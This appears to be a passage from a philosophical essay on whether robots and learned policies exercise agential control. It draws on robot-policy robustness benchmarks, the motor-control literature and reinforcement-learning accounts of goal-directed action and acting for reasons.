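This example uses invented numbers to show how PC works. A robot plans to carry a mug from the counter to the table without touching anything else. In the usual kitchen, the camera and lighting are as they were in training, the mug is within 10 centimetres of its normal place, and the arm starts from its normal position. In the changed kitchen, the camera is tilted, the mug may be anywhere on the counter, and the arm starts from a different position each time. The robot makes 200 attempts in each kitchen.

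| Level of match with the plan | Usual kitchen | Changed kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The mug reaches the table | 184 ÷ 200 = 0.92 | 58 ÷ 200 = 0.29 |
| The mug reaches the table and the robot touches nothing else | 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75 | 24 ÷ 200 = 0.12 |

When the robot delivers the mug but knocks over a glass, it reaches the looser level but not the stricter one. Pooling the attempts from both kitchens would give a rate of 242 ÷ 400, or about 0.61, for the looser level. That is not the rate in either kitchen, and it would rise if we ran more attempts in the usual one.

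Suppose also that on 40 attempts in the changed kitchen, the planner couldn't find the mug and never formed the plan. PC requires the plan-state to play a causal role in every case, so those attempts aren't counted. The robot's control at the looser level becomes 58 ÷ 160, or about 0.36. A plain success rate would count those 40 failures the same way as failures to carry out the plan.

### Robot policies under changed conditions

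Engineers already run tests that resemble this calculation. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven kinds of condition to produce 10,030 versions of these tasks. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene or rotated it by 2 to 10 degrees. They started the arm with its joints at different angles, moved the target object or added objects from a list of 416, and altered the colour and direction of the light. In other versions, they changed the background, the image quality or the wording of the instruction. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 camera variants, 1,550 starting positions, 1,525 layouts and 1,142 lighting conditions.

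The policies of 2025 were fragile. One of them, π0, succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks, but on only 15.8% when the camera moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Its success rate fell less when the lighting or layout changed, to 79.6% and 70.4% respectively.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six newer systems through the same variants three times each. These are the average success rates of four of them, including π0.5, the movement policy in EmbodiedSkills:

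| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Starting position | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% | 74.9% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 93.7% | 79.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 40.2% | 55.6% | 94.5% | 75.9% |

If these policies have plan-states at all, GR00T-N1.7 has control to degree 0.98 over its goals on the standard tasks, but only 0.38 when the arm's starting position changes. The standard scores are almost identical and don't reveal this drop. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.2% with changed starting positions, but 60.9% with changed cameras and 58.4% with changed layouts. Shepherd's histogram describes such systems better than a ranking would.

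Even one kind of robustness score depends on how large the changes are. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) succeeded on 80.4% of the easiest LIBERO-Plus variants and 53.3% of the hardest. Training can also raise low scores. *ZimaBlue* (2026) trained its policy on LIBERO-Plus variants, which raised its success rate with changed cameras from 58.1% to 95.4%.

Real robots show similar weaknesses, though the samples are small. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 moved a cucumber successfully in nine of ten trials under normal conditions, seven of ten under changed lighting, and four of ten with a carrot beside the cucumber.

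The standard LIBERO tasks may also be too easy in the way that the angel's fall is. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects barely affected several policies' performance, whereas moving the target object greatly reduced it. They concluded that the policies had memorised where objects usually were. The policies were using their cameras rather than simply replaying movements, because success fell almost to zero when the team blacked out every camera. But a policy that relies on the usual positions can still score very well when the tests use those positions.

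The LIBERO-Plus simulator checks whether the arm achieved the goal, but not how well it followed the means in its plan, which PC also allows for. A clumsy success therefore counts as much as a clean one. The scores also can't show whether a particular success was deviant, since that depends on the causal route. Wang, Rao and colleagues similarly point out that an overall success rate doesn't identify why an episode failed.

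### Whose plan is it?

The main objection to using success rates in this way is that they measure control without showing whose control it is. We could treat the target angle of the robot's wrist controller as a plan and count how often the wrist comes within a degree of it. The controller might score 0.99, but that would not make it an agent, just as a thermostat's reliability does not make it one. Shepherd accepts that subsystems can have control. He excludes them from agential control only by requiring that a plan-state belong to the agent, and he relies on an intuitive understanding of what belongs to an agent. Intuitively, a person's intentions belong to her and the states of her early visual system do not, but our intuitions about robots are much weaker.

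*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot system with a high-level planner and a separate "action expert" that produces the movements. Changing the camera position cut its success on LIBERO-Plus to 9.8%. That score is consistent with saying that the robot had a plan and carried it out badly, but also with saying that the planner and the action expert had different plans and only the action expert failed.

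Successes are ambiguous in the same way. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to look at camera images, reason in words and specify the next position of a robot's hand. Software outside the model works out the joint angles, and the robot's controller moves the arm. On a real two-armed robot that it had not encountered in training, the model succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. That figure might measure the control of a single agent made up of the model and the robot, or the model might be the agent and the robot its tool, as a crane is for its driver.

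A single end-to-end policy may or may not have a plan-state, an internal state that represents the goal and steers the arm towards it. The instruction expresses a person's plan, so it doesn't show that the policy has such a state. Success on a fixed task can't settle the question, but tests that alter the instruction provide some evidence. If the policy has no plan-state, PC doesn't apply, however high the success rate.

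Shepherd could reply that science will show which states belong to an agent. He already treats it as an empirical question whether a person's motor commands are part of her plan-state. He also doesn't need to show that every state involved in execution belongs to the agent, because PC requires only that the agent's plan-state help cause the behaviour. So if "grasp the mug" is the robot's own plan, turning the hand can be an exercise of the robot's control even if the joint targets belong to a module.

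This is an important advantage of Shepherd's account, but the account's answer then depends entirely on whether the robot owns the plan. In his review of Wu, Shepherd writes that philosophers should usually avoid arguing from the personal/subpersonal distinction. Yet his third requirement on plan-states needs that distinction or something close to it. Buehler's executive system could supply a criterion, for instance by counting a plan as the robot's if it coordinates the robot's other systems. Wu also needs a criterion, because he defines a feature as controlled only if the agent, not merely one of its parts, intended it.

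## Is skilled movement intelligent or merely mechanical?

A plan can belong to an agent even if the machinery that carries it out is no more intelligent than a thermostat. On some accounts of human skill, a person knows what to do and decides to do it, and trained routines in the motor system then produce the movement. Similarly, the robot's intelligence, if it has any, would end at the subgoal "grasp the mug", and the turn of its hand would be a mechanical consequence.

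### Knowledge above, routine below

Many neuroscientists have held that motor skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. Their best-known evidence comes from H.M., a patient who could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery. He practised drawing while watching his hand in a mirror and improved over several days, although he didn't remember having practised.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, deny that H.M. acquired a skill, because a skilled person must also know which action to select and how to start it. More recent research offers them some support. According to the review *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, people improve at mirror drawing mainly by using deliberate strategies, so H.M. may have worked out a strategy from scratch in each session.

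Stanley and Krakauer also argue that skill is under rational control, since a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. Gilbert Ryle's example was a clown who trips just as clumsy people do, but deliberately and after much rehearsal. The part of skill that isn't knowledge is "motor acuity". With practice, movements become smoother and vary less, much as people get better at judging the angle of a line. Stanley and Krakauer think this acuity may require no knowledge.

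David Papineau reached a similar view in 2013, arguing that a cricket batter's stroke is more like a reflex than a consciously controlled movement. The ball arrives too fast for deliberation, the unconscious dorsal stream guides the hands, and thinking about a practised movement can spoil it. The batter's conscious contribution is a strategy, such as batting aggressively. The strategy readies a set of strokes, and the ball then triggers one of them.

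### Fridland's five features

Fridland (2016), in *Skill and motor control*, calls these hybrid accounts, because they combine an intelligent component with an unintelligent one. She argues that if they are right, motor control should have some combination of five features:

- **Ballistic:** once a routine has started, the person can't stop it.
- **Invariant:** a routine runs in much the same way every time, and practice makes all of its details more uniform.
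- **Independent of the overall course of the action:** one system sets the path of the movement, and another merely follows it.
- **Insensitive to meaning:** what the person is trying to achieve makes no difference to how the routine unfolds.
- **Independent of personal-level intentions:** an intention can trigger a routine but has no further influence on it.

Papineau doesn't list these features himself. Fridland attributes several of them to his account because typical reflexes, such as the knee jerk, have them.

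Typing provides evidence against the first. In 1982, Gordon Logan found that expert typists could stop in the middle of a word when they heard a signal, and that faster typists took no longer to stop than slower ones. Jessica Cohen and Russell Poldrack later trained beginners to press keys in response to cues until a second task no longer interfered with their performance. The beginners could still stop as quickly as before. Fridland expects experts to be better than novices at stopping, but accepts that these studies don't show it.

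Even top athletes don't repeat a skilled movement exactly. Practice makes movements more uniform, but mainly in the details that affect the result.

### Correcting only what matters

In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan used a theory called optimal feedback control to explain how people reliably reach the same goal with movements that differ in detail each time. They proposed that the motor system uses feedback to correct only the deviations that interfere with the task. If somebody knocks your elbow while you are reaching for a cup, but your hand stays on course, you don't need to move the elbow back.

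Jörn Diedrichsen tested the theory in 2007 by asking people to reach with both hands at once. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, a single cursor showed the average position of the two hands. When something disturbed one hand, people with two cursors corrected the movement with that hand alone, whereas people with one cursor used both hands.

A simplified calculation shows why this is efficient. Suppose a disturbance pushes the left hand 2 cm to the left. With one cursor, the average is then off by 1 cm. The left hand could move back 2 cm, or each hand could move 1 cm to the right. If the cost of a correction is the square of its size, the options compare as follows:

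- left hand alone: 2² = 4
- both hands: 1² + 1² = 2

Sharing the correction between the hands takes less effort. Each hand ends up 1 cm from its original path, but the two errors cancel, so the motor system doesn't need to correct them. With two cursors, the right hand is already on target and moving it would create an error, so the left hand has to make the whole correction.

A system that planned a path for each hand and then followed it would return the left hand to its path in both conditions. Todorov and Jordan therefore reject a strict separation between planning a path and executing it. Fridland uses their conclusion against the third feature.

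Stanley's co-author Krakauer gives further evidence in *The intelligent reflex* (2019), which discusses a muscle response that begins 50 to 100 milliseconds after a jolt, before a person can react voluntarily. In a 1981 experiment, David Marsden and colleagues suddenly pulled crouching volunteers off balance by the left hand. If a volunteer's right hand gripped a table, the muscle that straightens the right elbow tightened to steady the body. If the right hand held a teacup, the response reversed, which helped keep the tea from spilling. So a cricket stroke's speed doesn't show that it is unintelligent. Krakauer suggests that practice can turn slow, deliberate solutions into fast responses that a person can retrieve without working them out again.

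Fridland's case against the last two features is less direct. The motor system must distinguish the deviations that matter from those that don't. She thinks the simplest explanation is that it responds to the content of the person's goals throughout the movement. However, the calculation above required only a number to minimise, not an understanding of what a target is. The experiments show that information about the goal affects the details of movement. This is strong evidence against the fifth feature, but sensitivity to meaning may require more.

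Some motor learning also seems to occur regardless of the agent's goal. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) describes a study by Mazzoni and Krakauer in which volunteers steered a cursor with a hand they couldn't see. The cursor moved at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. When the researchers explained this, the volunteers adjusted their aim and immediately hit the target. But over the following attempts, their movements drifted away from where they were aiming. The motor system kept adjusting to reduce the mismatch between their aim and the cursor's movement, even though they had already solved the task. In a similar experiment with 320 attempts instead of 80, volunteers eventually learned to counteract the drift.

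This challenges Fridland's claim that motor control is "intelligent all the way down". But the drift depends at least partly on intention. Another study found that this learning was strongest around where people most often aimed, rather than where their hands went.

### The interface problem

If intentions influence a movement throughout, they must have some way to do so. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia raised this as the "interface problem" in 2014. They hold that intentions are propositional, meaning that they have sentence-like contents that a person can combine with beliefs in reasoning. Motor representations have a different format, which the motor system uses to produce movement and which reflects what the body can do. Yet when a person intends to grasp a mug, it is normally no coincidence that her motor system also represents grasping it.

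Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute, to type four-letter words. A cue indicated whether to type the whole word or only the letters that one hand normally types. Typing only one hand's letters made them much slower and less accurate, because typists don't usually know which hand types which letter. The intention to type a word produces the right keystrokes, although the typist has little access to how it does so.

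Butterfill and Sinigaglia answer that an intention can point to a motor representation without translating it. Someone who says "Follow this route" about a line on a map doesn't have to describe the route, because the map shows it. Similarly, an intention might mean "do *this*", where "this" refers to a movement that the motor system represents. Myrto Mylopoulos and Élisabeth Pacherie object that the agent would already need some way to tell which motor representation to point to, which seems to require the translation that the proposal was meant to avoid.

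Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest instead that people have special concepts for actions they can perform. Having such a concept depends on having a motor schema, a stored outline of a movement. The motor system fills in the details, such as how wide to open the hand, from what the person currently perceives. Shepherd replies that this doesn't explain how a concept used in reasoning connects with a schema in a motor format.

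Shepherd proposes that intentions can have contents in both formats. In the cursor experiments, a volunteer's aim came from explicit reasoning, but it also set the expectation that her motor system used for learning. He concludes that the intention probably specified the direction in a form the motor system could use. One objection is that this only moves the interface problem inside the intention. Shepherd responds that people combine maps, quantities and sentences in their thinking all the time, so everyone has to explain how different formats work together. This is a fair response, but it doesn't solve the interface problem.

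Pavese, in *Practical Representation*, compares the motor system to an electronic keyboard. Some keyboards have only single keys, while others also have a button that plays a whole sequence of notes, so two keyboards can produce the same tune from different commands. Similarly, practice can turn a series of movements into one command, a process called chunking. This would explain the typists' difficulty, because they can't easily separate out one hand's keystrokes if the whole word has become a single command. Pavese describes the commands that intentions are translated into, but relies on psychologists to explain how the translation happens.

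These proposals are hard to test against one another. In *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action*, Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2020) discuss the related problem of how motor representations influence what people know, and conclude that the evidence needed to choose between the proposed answers isn't yet available.

A similar problem arises for a vision-language-action model, which receives words and outputs movements. Researchers have an advantage here because they can change the words or block connections inside the network and see how the robot arm moves.

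### Five tests for a learned policy

Each of Fridland's features suggests a test.

| Feature | Sign that a policy has it |
|---|---|
| Ballistic | A movement continues even when the instruction or the scene changes partway through |
| Invariant | The arm makes nearly the same movement in different circumstances |
| Independent of the overall course | After a push, the arm returns to its planned path even if the push didn't affect the task |
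| Insensitive to meaning | Naming a different object, or typing nonsense, doesn't change the movement |
| Independent of the agent's intentions | Changing the robot's current subgoal doesn't affect how it moves |

The automatic retry in the refund case has all five. It resends the same request regardless of the customer's complaint or what the model has since decided, and the model can't stop it.

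Robots are usually ballistic for short periods. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that π0.5 predicts ten movements at a time and carries out five before it gets a new image. Another policy, SmolVLA, carries out 50 by default. Designers can shorten these periods, so ballistic movement reflects a robot's settings more than what it has learned.

On the third test, the lowest layer of many robots matches what the hybrid accounts describe. A PD controller corrects every error in a joint's angle, whether or not the error matters to the task. The policy above it could still behave as Todorov and Jordan's theory predicts, by issuing new joint targets after a push instead of returning to the old path. Success rates can't show whether it does, because a robot may complete the task either way.

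Researchers have studied sensitivity to meaning much more closely. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made almost the same movement. It also reached for the usual place after the team removed the salad dressing, which suggests invariance as well. These were individual demonstrations, not measured rates. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues named a different target object, and the models still carried out the original task.

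*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 that used the paper's own steering method still succeeded on 96.2% of attempts in one set of LIBERO tasks, but on only 5.4% in another set, LIBERO-Goal. According to *LangForce* (2026), the scenes in LIBERO-Goal are inherently ambiguous, so a picture alone doesn't show which task to do. A high score on other task sets may therefore be very weak evidence that the policy uses its instructions.

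*APT* (2026) explains mathematically why training can produce such policies. Let *a* be the movement in a demonstration, *ℓ* the instruction and *v* the image. Then

I(*a*; *ℓ* | *v*) ≤ H(*ℓ* | *v*)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the movement once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero and the instruction adds nothing to the prediction. If each scene comes with two equally common instructions, the right side is one bit and the instruction can improve the prediction. Many robot datasets are closer to the first case, so training on them favours the simpler policy that relies on the image alone.

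A policy can also respond to words without responding to what they mean. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the policy GR00T-N1.6 on instructions that identified a target by position or colour. Guessing would have been right half the time. The policy was right every time for position, but only 5% of the time for colour. The word "red" triggered a downward movement even when the red target was at the top, much like a stimulus triggering a reflex.

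Zhang and colleagues compared six released policies by keeping familiar scenes the same but asking for a different task. They recorded whether the gripper went to the right object and whether the robot completed the task:

| Policy | Success on original tasks | Reached the right object after the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 14.5% | 5.9% |
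| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 42.6% | 27.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 33.0% | 24.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 44.6% | 29.6% |

The policies failed in different ways. In a closer study of five scenes, the first three policies kept going to the place that the original task required. The π policies usually went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. Papineau's account of batting describes the π policies rather well, because the instruction selects a practised movement, which then runs largely regardless of where the object is.

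The newer π0.5 does only slightly better than π0. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, a set of unfamiliar but feasible instructions for familiar scenes, on which π0.5 succeeded only 12.3% of the time.

Even so, π0.5 is somewhat sensitive to meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction influences its movements by two routes. The words affect how the network processes the image, which helps it locate the named object, and they also influence the movement directly. The team moved the named object and ran 200 attempts under each of three conditions. The gripper reached the object 29 times with both routes open, never with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked. The policy had therefore learned some connection between the word and the object, but a cruder association often overrode it.

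The team then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second, without retraining. This raised success from 31.7% to 44.7% when objects had moved, but only from 29.6% to 34.3% when the task had changed. The best retrained policy in the comparison reached 37.1% on the changed tasks.

The fifth test concerns the robot's own goals, such as a planner's subgoal or an internal state that represents the task, rather than a person's instruction. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers replaced π0.5's internal encoding of one task with that of another, and the arm went to the other task's object. This suggests that the arm's movement depends at least partly on the policy's internal goals, if we can call them that.

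### Intelligent execution and the agent's own execution

If a later policy passed all these tests, its corrections would be flexible, suited to the task and responsive to the robot's current goal, but they might still not be the robot's own doing.

When a passenger asks a taxi driver to take her to the station, the driver adjusts to her goal throughout the journey. He goes round a closed road, ignores deviations that don't matter, and stops if she changes her mind. His driving has none of Fridland's five features, but he, not the passenger, steers the car.

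We can't conclude that the motor system's work belongs to the agent just because the motor system is not a second person. An aircraft's autopilot is not a person either. It holds the course the pilot selected and corrects for the wind, yet it is at least doubtful that each adjustment of the tail is something the pilot does. Even when no other agent is involved, we still need to explain what connects the adjustments to the pilot.

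A lack of flexibility also doesn't show that a movement isn't the agent's own. A darts player can't stop his arm in the final instant of a throw, but the throw is still his. So neither the presence nor the absence of Fridland's features settles whether a movement is the agent's own. Her argument is about whether motor control is intelligent, so this isn't an objection to it. She accepts that motor representations are probably subpersonal.

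More intelligent execution can make it harder to explain why a movement is the agent's own, because it adds to Shepherd's worry about "two centers of agency". A movement policy that interprets instructions, finds objects and revises its own course is a more plausible rival to the robot's planner than a crude wrist controller is.

Shepherd's account of intention could close part of this gap for people. If a person's intention itself specifies where her hand should go, in a form the motor system can use, at least the direction of her movement comes from a state that is hers. Shepherd doesn't claim that intentions specify the finest details. Fridland suggests, more generally, that the more closely intentions and motor states are integrated, the more controlled an action may be.

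Integration in a robot would require the planner's goal to shape the movement as it unfolds, and events during the movement to be able to change the goal or the plan. Passing a command downward would not be enough. The route through the image in π0.5 is a small part of this, since a single instruction both helps to locate an object and guides the arm to it. But the experiment traces the influence of a person's words, and can't show that the resulting goal belongs to the robot.

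Intelligence is also different from rationality. Fridland calls motor control intelligent because it adapts appropriately to circumstances and goals. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes motor control open to rational criticism. Yannig Luthra holds that people's control over their actions depends partly on non-rational capacities, while Chiara Brozzo argues that some motor representations are themselves intentions, which we can judge as reasonable or unreasonable. If a robot steered its hand around the glass because training had penalised collisions, the correction would be intelligent in Fridland's sense. But the robot, like Beer's circle-catcher, might have no reason of its own for making it.

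## Habit, planning and acting for reasons

When the robot steers its hand around a glass, it acts for a reason only if it does so because of a consideration that, from its own standpoint, favours the movement. Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever may be trying to get food, or it may only be repeating what was rewarded before. Psychologists call the first kind of control goal-directed and the second habitual. These roughly correspond to model-based and model-free methods in reinforcement learning, and in simple versions of those methods we can see exactly where a choice comes from.

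### Stored values and looking ahead

A model-free system learns how good each action tends to be, but not what the action leads to. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how this works in Q-learning, a typical method of this kind. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

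error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the system's estimate of the reward it will get from now on if it takes the action it currently rates highest. The number γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot has to turn its hand towards a mug's handle and then close its hand on it. It gets a reward of 1 for closing and 0 for turning. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error.

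| Attempt | Error for turning | New value of turning | Error for closing | New value of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |

Turning gains value on the second attempt, although it has never earned a reward, because it leads to a state in which closing the hand already has value. After many attempts, the value of turning approaches 0.9. The robot then turns its hand because this value is higher than the values of its other options. The value does not encode the fact that turning brings the handle within reach.

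A model-based system learns separately which state each action leads to and how much reward each state brings. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that stores this information in two tables. To choose an action, it works through the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the rewards it expects from each, and takes the first action in the sequence with the highest total. A robot using R-Max would also turn its hand, but it would do so because its tables imply that turning makes a grip possible and that gripping leads to reward.

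### The devaluation test

We usually can't tell these two robots apart by watching them. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that goal-directed and habitual control in people can also produce the same action, separately or together. Psychologists therefore use outcome devaluation, which tests whether behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome.

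In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat as much as it wants, and gives the rat the lever again. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing now leads to something it doesn't want. The rat's pressing was goal-directed if it now presses much less than rats that are still hungry for the food, and a habit if it presses as much as they do.

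We can give the robot a similar test. Reaching for the mug succeeds 80% of the time, and a delivered mug is worth 1 as long as somebody wants it. Waiting is worth 0.1. Then the person who asked for the mug leaves the house, so delivering it is now worth nothing.

| | Stored value of reaching | Planner's value of reaching | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants the mug | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
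| The person has left | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 |

The model-free robot still reaches, because its stored value for reaching, 0.8, is higher than the 0.1 for waiting. The planner recomputes the value of reaching, gets 0 and waits. If the model-free robot is still learning and corrects half of the error each time, its value for reaching falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05 over four unrewarded attempts, and it stops. We therefore learn little from its choices beyond the first few after the change. If its developers have frozen its values, it will keep reaching indefinitely.

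A model-free robot can pass the test if its training covered the change. If its observations showed whether anyone was at home, and training included both cases, it would have stored a value of about 0.8 for reaching when somebody was there and about 0 when nobody was. It would then wait when nobody was home, without looking ahead. So the test is informative only if the outcome loses its worth in a way that training didn't cover.

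Model-free learning may also not be a good model of habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* cites more recent accounts on which habits strengthen through repetition rather than through a record of past rewards. This doubt matters less for robots, because we can examine directly what their behaviour responds to.

To answer questions about execution, we need to devalue the result of a small movement rather than the result of the whole task. Turning the hand is useful because it lets the robot grip the mug's handle. Suppose the robot is informed that the handle is cracked and will break off, so it should hold the mug by the body. A planner above the movement policy might respond correctly by changing the subgoal. If the hand still turns towards the handle, the robot's fetching is goal-directed but the turn of its hand is a habit.

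Learned agents are easier to test than rats in one respect. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an experimenter can copy a trained machine exactly and use the copy for comparison. One copy of the robot could face an intact handle and the other a cracked one, with everything else the same. Because a system may choose partly at random, the experimenter would have to compare repeated runs.

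A language model may respond as a person would because its training text describes how people respond, a complication that Schulz and Scheuber discuss in connection with psychiatric states such as anxiety. If a refund agent drops a refund after learning that the customer has withdrawn the complaint, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. That would be a serious problem for a study of human goal-directed control, but it is less serious here because the withdrawal still changes what the agent does, whether or not the process resembles a human one.

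Such agents can also have something like habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed one in grid worlds that it had to cross to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In another grid, the agent had no use for a key, but a key lying on one of two equally short routes influenced which route it took. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions didn't always suppress this association.

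### Butlin's case for reasons

Butlin first asks a less demanding question, whether learning systems are agents at all. He adopts part of Fred Dretske's account, on which behaviour is action if it comes from an internal state that indicates something about the environment, and if the system learned to connect that state to the behaviour because of what the state indicates. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But so does AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, which nobody would naturally call an agent.

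Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's training can't be sensitive to this value, since labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output helps to determine the next input, and the system learns to use this. The robot learned to turn its hand because turning led to a state from which it could get a reward. On Butlin's view, the robot is a minimal agent and the turn is its action.

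He doesn't claim that every such action is done for a reason. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems which search ahead using a model of the environment are capable of a further form of agency, which we can reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* quotes the central claim that these systems represent and act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". In the mug case, the relevant fact is that reaching will probably deliver a mug that somebody wants. The planner represents this fact and stops reaching when it is no longer true.

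Other work also treats knowledge of consequences as important. Liljeholm, in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, reports Hornsby's suggestion that the standard causal story about action leaves out people's knowledge of how to bring things about. The Q-learning robot has no such knowledge, only a record that turning its hand leads to reward. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further than Butlin by treating the ability to model the outcomes of alternative actions as essential to agency. By that standard, a purely habitual robot would not be even a minimal agent.

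Dung objects that Butlin has described goal-directed control, which differs from acting for reasons. Philosophers usually take reasons to depend on states of the whole person, such as beliefs and desires. If calculating possible outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, the calculations of a person's motor system might count as intentional action, although she can neither reflect on them nor experience them. This case is plausible because many neuroscientists think the motor system predicts the results of its own commands.

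Butlin's requirement that agents learn gives him a partial reply. He says a program is not an agent if it plans with a model its programmer supplied, because such a program has little autonomy. That would exclude a robot controller that looks ahead with equations an engineer wrote, but not the human motor system, which learns to make its predictions.

Dung proposes that an agent acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. He takes beliefs to be states that carry information, that the system can combine with different goals, and that it adjusts in light of new evidence. He thinks some present or near-future model-based systems might have such beliefs. Reflecting on reasons is harder for a robot, but Dung leaves open whether it is necessary, so his proposal doesn't rule out that a robot could act for reasons without this ability.

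### Intention without a planner

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in January 2025 that intention doesn't require planning. They compare model-based agents to the slow, deliberate thinking psychologists call System 2, and model-free agents to the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. People act intentionally in both ways. A driver who takes her usual turning on the way to work does so intentionally, even if she is thinking about something else. Ashton and Franklin conclude that the structured, reactive behaviour of a model-free agent can be intentional too. They observe that nobody has had to decide which kind of thinking intention belongs to, because nearly all people are capable of both.

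But that fact also weakens the comparison. If the driver remembers that her office is closed today, she can turn round, because her habits belong to somebody who can also think about where she is going. A system with only stored values cannot think about where it is going. Its behaviour resembles human habit, but it may lack what makes us willing to call human habits intentional. Ashton and Franklin's conclusion is more plausible for a robot that has a planner as well as habits.

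A system labelled "model-free" may still plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The network had trained for 250 million steps with a model-free method, and its designers gave it no model of the game.

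The team looked for plans inside the network in three steps:

1. They trained simple classifiers to read off from the network's internal activity, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board.
2. They followed the predictions over time. The predicted pushes joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and in one example the network dropped a short route that wouldn't work and formed a longer one.
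3. They altered the internal activity to represent a different route, and this steered the network's behaviour.

Training that only adjusted the network according to its rewards had thus produced a system that forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. If searching ahead is what matters, as Butlin argues, we have to find out whether a trained network does it and can't infer this from the name of its training method. We would also have to examine a robot's movement policy, which might only associate images with movements or might predict where the glass will be if the hand opens wider.

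### Deliberation has to start somewhere

It may seem that a correction in mid-reach can't be done for a reason because it happens too quickly for anyone to think it over. Peter Railton, and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, have answered this kind of worry with a regress argument:

1. Suppose that a person acts for a reason only if she has first deliberated about what to do.
2. Deliberating is itself something that people do, and they do it for reasons. A doctor goes over a list of diagnoses again because the first one doesn't explain the fever.
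3. So before the doctor went over the list, she must have deliberated about whether to do so, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations, so nobody would ever act for a reason.

People do act for reasons, so the supposition that they always have to deliberate first must be false. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people already have an ability to respond to reasons, which deliberation improves but cannot create.

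We can avoid the regress by requiring only that a person *could* deliberate about what she does, because then she doesn't have to deliberate each time. Dung's condition is of this sort, and so is Baril's requirement that an agent be disposed to endorse her desires. This response is better than rejecting the second step and saying that deliberation consists of thoughts that simply occur to a person. If the doctor's train of thought merely happened to her, it is unclear why following it would make an action rational.

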